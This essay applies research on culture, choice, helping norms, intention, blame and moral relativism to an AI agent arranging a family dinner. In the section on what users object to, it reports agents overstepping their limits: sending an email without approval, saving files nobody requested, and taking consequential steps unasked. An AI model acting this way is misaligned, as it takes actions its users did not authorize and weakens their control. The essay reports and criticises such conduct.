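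The Anglo-American children were most motivated when they had chosen for themselves, while the Asian American children were most motivated when someone they trusted, such as their mother, had chosen. A choice by the experimenter, who was a stranger, did not have this effect on them, and neither did a choice by pupils at another school in the second study. So even the children who welcomed other people's choices cared who was choosing, and an agent that picks a guest's meal is more like the experimenter than the mother.

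In *Who Makes the Choice?*, Bao and Lam (2008) tested whether closeness could explain the result. They asked 56 children in Hong Kong about their after-school courses. The 33 who had chosen their own course rated their motivation at 5.09 out of 6 on average, and the 23 whose mothers had chosen rated it at 4.51. But the gap appeared only among children who felt less close to their mothers. Close mothers might know what their children like, so Bao and Lam then ran an experiment in which 58 children solved word puzzles that they or, supposedly, their mothers had picked. Choice again mattered less to the children who felt close to their mothers, and a third study found the same with teachers. However, the puzzle experiment assigned one school class to each condition, so other differences between the two classes could have affected the result.

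Bao and Lam separate freedom of choice from autonomy, which they define as fully endorsing what one does. A child can endorse a course that a mother chose, or choose freely from a list without liking anything on it. In their last study, with 99 children, autonomy mattered regardless of how close the children felt to their teachers. If that holds for adults, an agent should care less about who made a choice than about whether the person would endorse it, but it usually has little evidence of this when it has never dealt with the person.

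Younger children respond similarly. In *Who Makes the Choice?*, Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2023) studied 70 children aged four and five in Shanghai and Jiangsu. The children either decided for themselves whether to give a sticker to a sad toy monkey or were told that their mother or the experimenter had decided they must. Nearly all of them gave it away. Children with a good relationship with their mother were just as happy when she decided (1.92 out of 2) as when they decided themselves (1.90). Children with a poor relationship were less happy when she decided (1.47) than when they did (2.00). In a second experiment, children later shared more if their mother's decision had come with a reason.

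These samples are small, and they show how children feel about tasks and stickers, not how adults feel about commitments. Another well-known finding on culture and choice also became much weaker in a later test. In 1999, Kim and Markus reported that 74% of European Americans picked a pen in an uncommon colour, compared with 24% of East Asians. *Selecting the special or choosing the common?* (2022) describes a similar test with 729 people, which found a much smaller difference in the same direction (a correlation of 0.12 instead of 0.52). That doesn't refute the study of mothers, but it is a reason not to base an agent's defaults on the size of the original effect.

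### Duties to help, and help that nobody requested

People also disagree about when they must step in. In a 1990 study, the psychologist Joan Miller and her colleagues gave Indian and American children and adults stories about someone who failed to help. The person in need was the character's child, a friend or a stranger, and the need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor. Indians tended to see the failure as a moral matter in every case. Americans tended to do so only when a life was at stake or when parents neglected their own child's moderately serious need. In the other cases they saw helping as a personal decision.

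An agent built on the American view might do too little for an Indian family. But Miller's participants judged people who failed to help, not people who helped uninvited. A duty to help someone also does not include authority to make promises for them. A cousin who feels obliged to drive the silent guest to the dinner may still think only the guest can accept the invitation.

People also seem to differ in whether they welcome unrequested help. Taraneh Mojaverian and Heejung Kim reported in 2013 that Asian Americans benefited more from unprompted support than from support they had asked for, while the difference was smaller for European Americans. They suggest that asking can feel like a burden on the relationship, which unprompted support avoids. Yulia Chentsova-Dutton and Alexandra Vaughn found in 2012 that Russians gave advice more readily than European Americans did. An agent that always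 waits for a request could therefore fail to help some people who would have liked help but find it hard to ask.

People in different places respond to small everyday requests in much the same way. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) studied 41 hours of video of everyday life among speakers of eight languages, including English, Italian, Lao, Siwu in Ghana and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia. They identified 1,100 occasions, about one every 2.3 minutes, on which one adult signalled a need for immediate help, such as by asking for a knife or visibly struggling to reach a light switch. On average, people helped seven times as often as they refused and six times as often as they ignored the signal. How often people sought help depended on the activity, with more requests during cooking than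 conversation, but not clearly on language or culture. Relatives were no more helpful than friends and neighbours.

These results can all be true because Rossi and colleagues looked only at help that took little effort and was given immediately, between people who knew each other, after one of them had shown a need. An agent could reasonably assume that a guest who writes "I can't find the entrance" wants directions, whatever country the guest comes from. Miller's participants disagreed even about minor needs, but they were judging whether someone had a duty to help, which doesn't show how often people do help. None of these studies is about committing another adult to something.

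### Who decides for a patient

Medicine offers direct evidence on deciding for another adult. In a study published in 1995, the physician Leslie Blackhall and her colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at senior citizens' centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked who should decide about life support for a terminally ill patient. The share who thought the patient should decide was 65% among European Americans, 60% among African Americans, 41% among Mexican Americans and 28% among Korean Americans. The last two groups tended to prefer that the family decide.

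These are large differences between people in the same county, but a rule for each group would still fail many patients. A hospital that turned to the family of every Korean American patient would go against the views of the 28% who thought the decision was the patient's. If it turned to every European American patient directly, it would go against the views of up to 35% of them. The respondents were elderly people in one part of the United States three decades ago, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere or today.

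Blackhall and her colleagues recommended that doctors ask patients whether they want to make medical decisions themselves or leave them to their families. This accommodates both preferences, but it still favours individual choice to some degree, since the patient decides who will decide, and some families would find even the question cruel. Much less is at stake when an agent arranging a dinner asks a guest, "Should I check with you or with your daughter about the details?"

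### How the law treats a volunteer

Suppose a storm damages a roof while the owner is travelling, and a neighbour pays for repairs without being able to reach the owner. Legal systems disagree about whether the owner has to repay the neighbour. Those in the civil-law tradition, which draws on Roman law and includes most of continental Europe, have a doctrine for such cases called *negotiorum gestio*, the benevolent management of another person's affairs. The German Civil Code lets the neighbour recover the expenses on these conditions:

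- The neighbour was looking after the owner's affair, without instructions or any other authority to do so.
- Stepping in was in the owner's interest.
- It also matched the owner's actual wishes or, if nobody knew those, the wishes the owner would presumably have had.

The neighbour must also tell the owner as soon as possible and wait for a decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. Neighbours who should have realised that the owner would object have to pay for any resulting damage, even if they did the work carefully. So the German rule encourages people to step in but holds them responsible for misjudging what the owner wants.

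English common law gives the volunteer much less. In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Company* (1886), a man paid a premium that kept a life insurance policy from lapsing, to the benefit of others with an interest in it, and later sought repayment from the proceeds. The Court of Appeal refused. "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs," Lord Justice Bowen wrote. English law has no general right to payment for useful, unrequested work, though it makes exceptions, notably for people who rescue ships and cargo at sea.

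Germany and England, wealthy neighbours whose lawyers know each other's arguments, have disagreed about this for well over a century, so the disagreement is unlikely to be a mistake that one side will eventually notice. Both rules protect absent people, the German one from losses they would have wanted someone to prevent and the English one from bills they never agreed to.

The two traditions also separate reimbursing a helper from letting the helper represent the absent person. In German law, stepping in does not by itself give the neighbour power to sign a contract in the owner's name. The French Civil Code goes further and requires the owner to honour commitments that a useful manager made in the owner's interest. None of these systems gives much support to an agent that accepts an invitation for the silent guest, because the guest can be reached by phone, waiting an hour would do no serious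 harm, and the user is the main beneficiary of a final headcount.

### What users object to

The people stepping in so far have been mothers, relatives and neighbours. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people react when software acts for them. They had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. In the others, it found a payment deadline, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

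The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Their trust in the agent was 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the other tasks. All 20 complained that OpenClaw had sent the email without checking first, even though the task was to draft and send it. One student admitted having told OpenClaw to send the email but still wanted a safeguard that would hold the email until a person had reviewed the text.

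Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which a user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval. The email is an imperfect example, because the students gave its success the lowest rating of the five tasks (3.70), so part of their regret may have been about quality. The schedule is a clearer example, because students rated its success at 4.30 but eight of them were surprised that the agent had also saved a file in their folder, and some complained that it hadn't told them.

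The email was the only action that both reached another person and could not be undone. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show which of these mattered more. They also measured only the sender's regret. The emails went out from a test account, so nobody learned how a professor would have felt about getting one. In the dinner example, the guest might regret that the agent had settled the numbers even if the user was delighted.

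A larger American survey suggests that people are more willing to let agents communicate for them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person judged one task from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. For communication, 25.3% of answers favoured handing over the entire task, more than in any other area.

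The students and the survey's respondents may not disagree as much as this suggests. The respondents imagined a task, whereas the students had just watched an email go out. People may also want an agent to do a task but leave the last step to them. One respondent wanted an agent to coordinate an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". But when respondents described in their own words how the AI should work, only 8.8% of the usable answers included an explicit request to review, approve or control what it did. Nobody had prompted them to mention approval, so the share who want this is probably higher, but the survey is not strong evidence that most people want to confirm every final step.

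Wheeler and colleagues also asked respondents how much each task affected the well-being of people they cared about. After the researchers controlled for trust, expected savings and other factors, the answers did not predict how much of the task respondents wanted to hand over. Respondents may have trusted AI to treat those people well. Or people may think mostly about themselves when they delegate, in which case a user's willingness to let an agent act is weak evidence of what the other people involved would accept.

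People who write about their agents online complain more often about overstepping than about needless questions, though they complain more about some other problems, such as agents that keep running without making progress. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a task in ways their users had not expected. In 7.5% of these, the agent had done something outside the task, in 4.2% it had taken a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it had asked needless questions. An unwanted deletion makes a better story than an unnecessary question, so these figures don't show that agents overstep ten times as often as they ask too much. When Mittal and colleagues showed examples of such failures to 73 users, the ones those users had met most often differed from the ones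 most common on Reddit. Many of the posts also came from programmers, whose agents mainly change code.

The students and the survey's respondents all lived in the United States, and Mittal and colleagues kept only posts in English. A sample from one country cannot show whether people elsewhere would want the same preview of an email, or draw the line at email at all. It also cannot show whether being American explains these preferences. The students were young, technically trained and new to agents, and any of these could explain their caution. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to comparable people in several countries and also ask the people who receive the messages.

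### Stepping into a quarrel

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 forbids one kind of uninvited intervention. If a user is having difficulties with a peer, the model can offer supportive advice and suggest ways to approach the peer, but "in no circumstances" should it message the peer on its own to resolve the matter. OpenAI's reason is that a model should not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. This was a root rule, so a model could not relax it to fit local custom.

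Suppose the guest is silent because of an argument with the user last month. The agent may ask whether the guest is coming, because arranging a dinner requires asking the guests. It must not add that the user is sorry about the argument and hopes they can make up, even if that is true, because the user only asked it to arrange a dinner.

In some families, a relative who knew about the quarrel and did nothing would seem cold. An aunt might phone both sides without telling either, and both might be grateful not to have to make the first move. If Mojaverian and Kim are right that asking for help can itself be a burden, a rule that the agent must wait for the user's request will suit such families less well than families where people prefer to settle their own disputes.

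But the aunt can do this because she knows both people, has heard both sides, and is someone each of them can be angry with afterwards. The agent has usually heard only from the user, and the guest may well assume that the user sent whatever it writes and hold the user responsible for a clumsy peace offering. The studies of mothers also suggest that closeness makes an uninvited choice welcome, and an agent has no closeness of its own with either person. So the fact that people expect relatives to step in is weak evidence that they would accept it from a relative's software.

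The ban also burdens these families less than it may seem to. The agent can offer to write, so the user doesn't have to ask, or suggest that the aunt might help. The user can also give a standing instruction, such as "if my brothers and I fall out over plans, write to them and smooth it over", and the agent would then be acting on a stated goal. OpenAI allows the agent to advise the user, and the rule would be too strict if it didn't. The rule still leaves out people who would like a go-between but would be ashamed even to accept the offer of one, and nobody seems to have measured how many there are.

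### The guest's silence

The agent still has to tell the restaurant how many places to set, but it doesn't need a promise from the guest to do that. If the restaurant charges €30 for an empty chair and the agent estimates a 70% chance that the guest will come, holding a place costs the user €9 on average (0.3 × €30). If the user agrees, the agent can book for twelve and truthfully tell the restaurant that eleven guests have confirmed. The user takes on the commitment, and the guest remains free to stay at home.

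This solution fails when the booking binds the guest. The restaurant may ask for a card in each diner's name, or the family may split the bill among everyone who accepted. The agent would then be spending the guest's money on a guess. Coming to every family dinner for ten years doesn't mean the guest has agreed to pay for this one.

The agent also shouldn't treat silence as a yes. Among the small requests that Rossi and colleagues recorded, people ignored 108 and refused 90. Murrinhpatha speakers were especially likely to ignore a request, and Joe Blythe, one of the researchers, has speculated that this may be an accepted way to deal with persistent demands. People who refused usually just gave a reason, and only 18% of refusals included "no" or an equivalent. An invitation is a bigger matter than passing a knife, but a guest who writes "we have the children that weekend" has probably declined,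 and an agent looking for the word "no" would miss it.

Sometimes one person answers for another. If the guest's husband writes "we'll both be there", most families would probably count that as an acceptance from both, and the agent can do the same as long as nothing binding depends on it. In a family where the eldest brother replies for everyone, asking each adult to confirm separately might look like a challenge to his position, though a younger sister might be glad to be asked. The agent could thank the brother, send everyone the same message with the time and place, and add that anyone whose plans change can write back. The sister can then decline without contradicting her brother in front of the family.

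## Blame for harm that was not intended

Even a polite message giving the time and place of the dinner can do harm. If it arrives at eleven at night and wakes a guest's baby, how much the guest minds will depend partly on how the guest thinks it happened:

- Harm is intended if someone aims at it, for its own sake or as a means to something else. The agent might ring late because a guest who has just woken up is sure to answer.
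- Harm is foreseen if someone expects it without aiming at it. The agent knows that it is eleven where the guest lives and writes anyway, to save the table.
- Harm is accidental if nobody aims at it or expects it. The guest has flown abroad without telling anyone, and the agent writes at what it takes to be noon.
- Accidental harm is careless if a reasonable person would have prevented it. The agent never looked up the time difference.

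Under the doctrine of double effect, foreseen harm can be permissible where intended harm is not. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple version, in which people may cause harm as an unintended side effect of a good result. For example, an air force may bomb a weapons factory even though civilians nearby will die, but it may not bomb civilians to end the war sooner. The doctrine separates two of the dinner's side effects, because the cousin's money is what secures the table and waking the baby plays no part in securing it.

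In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report that people judge how wrong an act was mainly by what the person who did it wanted and believed, but that the outcome strongly affects how much they blame and punish that person. One reason is that people who learn of a bad outcome infer that somebody was careless. An agent that sends the same late message to two guests may hear nothing from the one who was still up and get a furious complaint from the other, a parent.

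### A stolen bag in ten societies

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere excuse unintended harm. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza, the Himba and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

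Each participant heard four short stories, in which a man took someone's bag, struck another person, poisoned the village well or ate forbidden food. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive. In others he did it by mistake, for instance because he thought the bag was his, or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and how it would affect his reputation.

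Overall, the odds of a rating one step harsher were five times as high when the man had meant to do it or had a motive. They were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for the well, but only 1.5 times as high for the forbidden food, where intention mattered least. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa.

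Theft was also the story on which the societies differed most. If a user who took money says "I thought that was my own account", people in Los Angeles may drop the matter, while people in some other places may still treat the money as stolen. However, the samples were small. Of the roughly 32 people in each society, about eight heard the story of the deliberate theft and about eight others heard the story of the mistaken one.

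A second set of stories varied the man's reasons for striking someone. Nearly everyone, including people on Yasawa, accepted self-defence and necessity, such as when the other person blocked his way to a bucket he needed to put out a fire. But when the man wrongly believed he was breaking up a real fight, people in Los Angeles showed him a good deal of leniency and people on Yasawa showed him none.

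No society judged the man more gently for sincerely believing, against his community's view, that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy. That is discouraging for a user who hopes to excuse a late message by explaining that nobody at home would mind it. The comparison is imperfect, because the man hit someone and presumably knew what his neighbours thought. A foreigner who doesn't know local bedtimes is a milder case, and it is also unclear whether local norms have any moral authority over the foreigner.

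### Whole societies or particular situations

Clark Barrett, who led the ten-society study, and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe later argued against dividing societies into those that care about intentions and those that don't. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) points out that every society in the study accepted some reasons as excuses, and that people in supposedly intention-minded societies often ignore intentions too. For example, many American laws hold people responsible whatever they meant or knew, a standard called strict liability, and ordinary Americans find it natural for offences such as speeding.

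In Madagascar, intent matters for some wrongs but not others. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, but readily distinguish accidents from deliberate harm when somebody kills a neighbour's chicken.

The evidence on food and sex is less settled than the forbidden-food result suggests. According to Kupfer and colleagues, early experiments found that people paid less attention to intent when an act was disgusting. Newer experiments made intent equally clear for disgusting acts and other acts, and the difference disappeared, including in Iran, where purity is an important moral value.

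Barrett and Saxe acknowledge that groups differ. They describe a study in which indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more harshly than did either North Americans or Indo-Fijians, who also live in Fiji. An agent that knew only that a guest was Fijian would not know which view to expect.

Some of these differences may concern how much care people expect rather than intention. Two people can agree that reasonable mistakes excuse the person who made them but disagree about which mistakes are reasonable. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think nobody should put anything in the well without being certain it is safe. As a legal example of a demanding standard, Kupfer and colleagues note that English courts can hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one.

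An agent can't easily plead ignorance under such a standard. A forgetful uncle might be forgiven for not knowing that a guest keeps the Sabbath, but an agent could have searched the user's messages for it in a second. The drawback is that the agent would be reading more of the guests' private information in order to offend them less.

### The chairman and the chief

The agent that writes at eleven to save the table foresees the disturbance and accepts it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, studied how people describe such cases. Participants read about a company chairman who starts a programme solely to make money. He knows that it will also affect the environment and doesn't care. In one version the programme harms the environment, and in the other it helps. The chairman's attitude is the same in both, but 82% of participants said that he harmed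 the environment intentionally, and only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Psychologists call this asymmetry the side-effect effect.

*Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures* (Robbins, Shepard and Rochat, 2017) retold the story as a decision about farming, made by a chief executive or a village High Chief. People in the United States and South Korea, and Mexican workers on a coffee plantation, answered much as Knobe's participants had. Samples from Costa Rica, Honduras and Guatemalan migrants in Mexico leaned the same way but were small. In Samoa and Vanuatu the pattern reversed, and people more often called the *helpful* effect intentional.

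Even in Samoa and Vanuatu, only a minority of people showed the reversal. About half of the Samoans and more than half of the people in Vanuatu gave the same answer to both versions. About 37% of the Samoans and 27% of the people in Vanuatu called only the help intentional, while about 15% in each place called only the harm intentional.

The leader's rank seems to explain much of the reversal. When the story was about a commoner instead of a chief, the share who called the help intentional fell from 92% to 42% in Samoa and from 89% to 56% in Vanuatu. Rank also mattered to Americans, but in how they judged harm. About 83% called the harm intentional when a chief executive or chief made the decision, but only 53% when a co-worker did. Americans judged a High Chief much as they judged a chief executive, so the title alone does not explain the reversal.

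Results from India conflict. Hindi speakers at two American universities showed the usual effect in a 2006 study. *Intentional Sin and Accidental Virtue?*, which reports four later experiments, found that Indians were more likely than Americans to call helpful side effects intentional, but no more likely to call harmful ones intentional. It links this difference to the view that helping is a moral duty, which Joan Miller had also found to be more common among Indians than Americans.

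The effect may also depend partly on how people interpret the question. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) argues that people take "did he intentionally help?" literally but not "did he intentionally harm?" If so, people may agree about what was in the chairman's mind. That would matter little to an affected party who is angry about the harm, but it is a reason not to treat these percentages as measurements of a culture's idea of intention.

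An agent's records could easily put its user in the chairman's position. Suppose the log contains the entry "guests may be asleep; sending now to keep the table". The user could cite it to show that the agent had considered the guests, but a guest could take it as proof that the agent knew they might be asleep and sent the message anyway.

### The same order, different levels

The largest international surveys on harm as a side effect concern runaway trolleys. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. In each of three dilemmas, a man could save five people at the cost of one life:

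| What the man would do | Role of the one death | Average share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley to a side track where one person stands | a side effect | 81% |
| Divert it to a loop, where one person's body stops it from coming back round to the five | arguably a means | 72% |
| Push a large person off a footbridge to stop it | a means, by physical force | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the level of approval varied considerably. Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice the one person. That contrast exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States ranked near the top of the Western countries and China and Japan near the bottom of the Eastern ones.

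Approval was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries). Awad and colleagues suggest that people who cannot easily replace their friends are more careful not to seem ruthless. Their sample was far from representative, since about three-quarters of the participants who gave details about themselves were men and a similar share were under 32.

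Bago and colleagues separated two things that make the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma seem worse, using a death as a means and using physical force. They collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries but excluded 81% of them from the main analysis, mostly because they already knew such dilemmas or had failed a check. In the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, people found the sacrifice less acceptable when the death was a means, and also when it took physical force. In the West, using a death as a means seemed especially bad when it also took force. The evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive elsewhere, but the Eastern sample for that test had only 323 of the 1,800 people the researchers had wanted.

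It is still unclear why the order is so widely shared. Awad and colleagues attribute it to basic mental processes, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for preferring this explanation to shared norms. Small-scale societies also differ from one another. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people in Papua's remote Yalimo valley favoured sacrifice less than Canadians did, whereas *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance among a farming population in Nicaragua.

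A shared ranking helps an agent compare two options but not decide whether either is acceptable. Nobody has shown that the ranking holds for small harms. If it does, people in most countries would mind more if the agent used a cousin's money as a means than if it caused a similar loss as a side effect. They could still disagree about whether saving a table justifies either.

### When software did it

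All these stories are about human wrongdoers. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* compared a humanoid robot with a person and found that wording strongly affected participants' judgments. After the researchers removed descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, participants saw more intention behind good outcomes than bad ones, for both the robot and the person. People may therefore assign different amounts of blame for the same late message depending on whether they read "the assistant decided to write" or "the software sent a message".

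PLOS's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes research by Minjoo Joo in Seoul in which participants blamed AI systems more when they thought the systems had humanlike minds. Giving an agent a name and a chatty manner might therefore shift blame to it from the user or the developer, even though the agent has no money to compensate anyone harmed.

Researchers have begun to compare how people in different countries judge AI. Some have studied how Americans and Japanese people judge robots in moral conflicts, and others have asked people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore who deserves credit or blame for content written with AI. Neither situation is like that of an agent that harms a bystander while running an errand. Nobody seems to have tested whether "it was an accident" excuses such harm more in one country than another, or whom people would expect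 to offer that excuse.

The guests might see the agent as the user's helper or as a company's product, and how harshly they judge it may depend on which. Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge the same wrong more leniently when a relative commits it than when a stranger does, though mostly in Western samples. Barrett and Saxe describe American students who judged a truck driver's accident by a stricter standard if the trip was for business. An aunt might therefore forgive her nephew for a late message and still be angry with the company whose software sent it.

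### Apology, repair and compensation

If "I did not mean to" is a weaker excuse in some places, an agent should not rely on it. Barrett and Saxe also describe legal disputes among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea in which speakers argue that only God can know why someone did something. Explaining that the agent meant well would probably not persuade people there.

Making up for the harm may travel better, because people often expect it even when they blame nobody. Barrett and Saxe give three examples:

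- In Madagascar, someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's bucket apologises and replaces it. Deliberate damage leads to a village assembly and a further penalty.
- Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, relatives and neighbours usually help to pay what a wrongdoer owes, but not for repeat offenders.
- American courts can order payment for a loss without finding that anyone acted wickedly, and juries can add punitive damages to express outrage.

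These examples come from three very different places, but they don't establish a universal rule. In historical records that Barrett and Saxe discuss, 16 of 38 societies had some form of strict liability, but it typically applied to killings, so this is weak evidence about how people judge a late message. The examples also don't show what relatives expect of each other over €60. Some cousins would want the money back the same day, and others might take prompt repayment as a sign that the user thinks they are petty.

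A sensible default would be for the agent to tell the user at once, propose a repair and leave the question of fault until later. It could suggest moving €60 from the user's own account into the shared one, and draft a note that begins with what happened and what the user has done about it. The user should decide whether to send the note, because an apology in the user's name may admit a fault that the user disputes. A lost night's sleep is harder to repair, and in that case a few words from the user will probably mean more than anything the agent could write.

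The Enga's stricter treatment of repeat offenders raises a difficulty for developers. If the same agent wakes a guest in each of a thousand families, each family sees a first offence, but the developer has seen the mistake many times and could have corrected it. The fact that the harm was an accident may therefore excuse the user more than the developer.

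## Whether local norms bind an outsider

A user whose agent sent a message that woke a guest's baby might say that people in his country write to each other at all hours. The guest might answer that the message arrived in her country, where people don't. The user assumes that a custom doesn't bind someone who never accepted it, and the guest assumes that it binds anyone who deals with people there. The usual argument for moral relativism favours the user, if anyone, though relativism may sound like support for the guest.

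### From difference to relativism

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies have different norms about matters such as shared money, illness and lateness.
2. No neutral standard ranks one society's norms above another's.
3. So each society's norms bind its own members and nobody else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morality from the philosophical claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group. Philosophers generally agree that the philosophical claim does not follow from the empirical one.

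One difficulty is that different customs can express the same values. Harman (1978) points out in *What Is Moral Relativism?* that people should drive on the left in England and on the right in France, but everyone should follow the same rule of driving on the side set by law and custom. He thinks differences over politeness, family responsibility and property may be similar. Two countries could agree that nobody should needlessly disturb people at rest and differ only in when people rest. In *Descriptive relativism*, Wong (1998) reports a relativist reply that this does not explain every dispute. People who disagree about eating animals, or about sacrificing one innocent person for a hundred others, may share all the relevant circumstances.

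The second premise needs its own support, because people can disagree when one side has its facts wrong, reasons badly or stands to gain from a particular answer. Even if reason cannot settle some disputes, a sceptic could conclude that nobody knows who is right, and others could conclude that moral judgements are neither true nor false.

If nobody can rank two norms, it doesn't follow that each has authority at home, since neither may have any. Local authority wouldn't help the guest either, because the user could ignore norms that bind only her compatriots. She needs the rule that people should follow the norms of the place where their actions have effects, and that rule is universal. Harman makes a similar remark about the view that whatever a society's principles forbid is wrong for its members.

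### Harman's and Wong's repairs

Harman offers two assumptions from which a form of relativism does follow:

- A moral demand applies to a person only if the person accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of factual ignorance, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as confusion or mental illness.
- Two people can accept different demands "all the way down" without any such mistake on either side.

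Together these imply that two people can be subject to different moral demands without a deeper moral demand on both of them that explains the difference. Harman's example is needless cruelty to animals. He thinks a demand against it applies to typical middle-class Americans, but the Hopi, as a 1950s ethnography described them, accepted no demand that strong.

The first assumption is the controversial one. Harman argues that a moral demand gives a person a compelling reason to act, and that someone has such a reason only if sound reasoning could lead them to decide to act. He accepts that the ban on killing may therefore not apply to some professional criminals. Many people would rather reject the assumption, since a demand can seem to apply even to a killer whom no argument would persuade. The theory also excuses the user less than it seems to. Under Harman's test, a user who already accepts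 that one shouldn't disturb people needlessly is subject to that demand no matter where the phone rings.

In a later note, *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman compares right and wrong to motion, which also exists only relative to a framework. The comparison leaves open which framework applies when one family arranges a dinner across a border.

In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, David Wong (2023) defends relativism as the best explanation of the evidence rather than trying to deduce it. He holds that the hardest moral disagreements are easier to explain if there is no single true morality. He contrasts traditions that highly value relationships and community with those that highly value individual autonomy and rights. In his view, moralities developed to regulate cooperation and to help individuals keep their own motives coherent. Several moralities can do this, but some cannot. According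 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expects every adequate morality to include some form of reciprocity. A family whose eldest brother answers invitations for everyone and a family whose adults each answer for themselves could both live by an adequate morality. A code that let the brother take from the others and never owe them anything would be inadequate.

An objectivist can answer that hard questions produce lasting disagreement even when they have one right answer. Wong's best evidence against this is what he calls moral ambivalence, in which people who disagree with a view still find it reasonable enough to doubt that their own is the only right one. How often this happens is an empirical question.

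### How a custom can bind a visitor

Visitors can have good reason to follow local customs even if relativism is false, because customs change the facts that ordinary principles apply to. Germans use the formal "Sie" with adult strangers, so a visitor who says "du" may insult someone without meaning to. A waiter may count on a tip where tipping is usual. Keeping one's shoes on shows disrespect in a Hindu temple but not in a railway station.

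Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, argues that such explanations leave something out. In one of her examples, you leave your campsite for the day, and the Rossi family from the next tent uses your grill for a feast, then puts everything back in order. You never notice and nobody is worse off, yet Valentini thinks the Rossis wronged you slightly. A property rule that allowed harmless borrowing would be just as morally acceptable, so she concludes the wrong must come from the rule people actually have. An agent could treat the cousin's account the same way by taking €60 on Monday and restoring it on Tuesday, before the cousin looks.

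Valentini explains the wrong as a failure of respect. People direct their lives through commitments, by which she means settled intentions, and respecting people includes respecting those commitments. A norm exists when enough people in some context are publicly committed to a requirement as a standard for everyone it covers, so breaking the norm disregards their commitment. Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, sets three conditions for an obligation:

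- The commitment is authentic, so its holders would not feel alienated from it if they reflected on it.
- It is morally permissible.
- Respecting it does not cost the other person too much.

Other considerations can still outweigh the obligation. The obligation is stronger when the commitment matters more to people's sense of who they are, so the duty not to swear in a sacred place is stronger than the duty to queue for a bus.

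Habits don't oblige anyone to follow them. Many Italians eat pasta every day, but they don't criticise people who eat something else. If records show that people in some country often write late, that may also be only a habit.

The content of a norm also determines whom it covers. The norm of queuing applies to anyone at a British bus stop, while the duty to attend Mass applies only to Catholics. A guest's Sabbath therefore doesn't oblige the user to stop work on Saturday, but the user does have a reason to plan around it. Valentini similarly thinks one should move a meeting by an hour so that somebody can attend a church service.

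Valentini's most useful case for an agent is a Japanese tourist in a German restaurant who feels uncomfortable about tipping, because people in Japan thank the staff instead. She thinks he should tip, because we can't learn every stranger's commitments and local norms are usually the best public guide to them, though she adds that expecting him to tip does him a very small wrong. This reasoning is weaker between people who know each other. If a guest's old messages show that she is happy to chat at midnight, the usual bedtime in her country matters much less. Valentini also assumes we know which context applies, which works for a restaurant but not for a message sent from one country to a phone in another.

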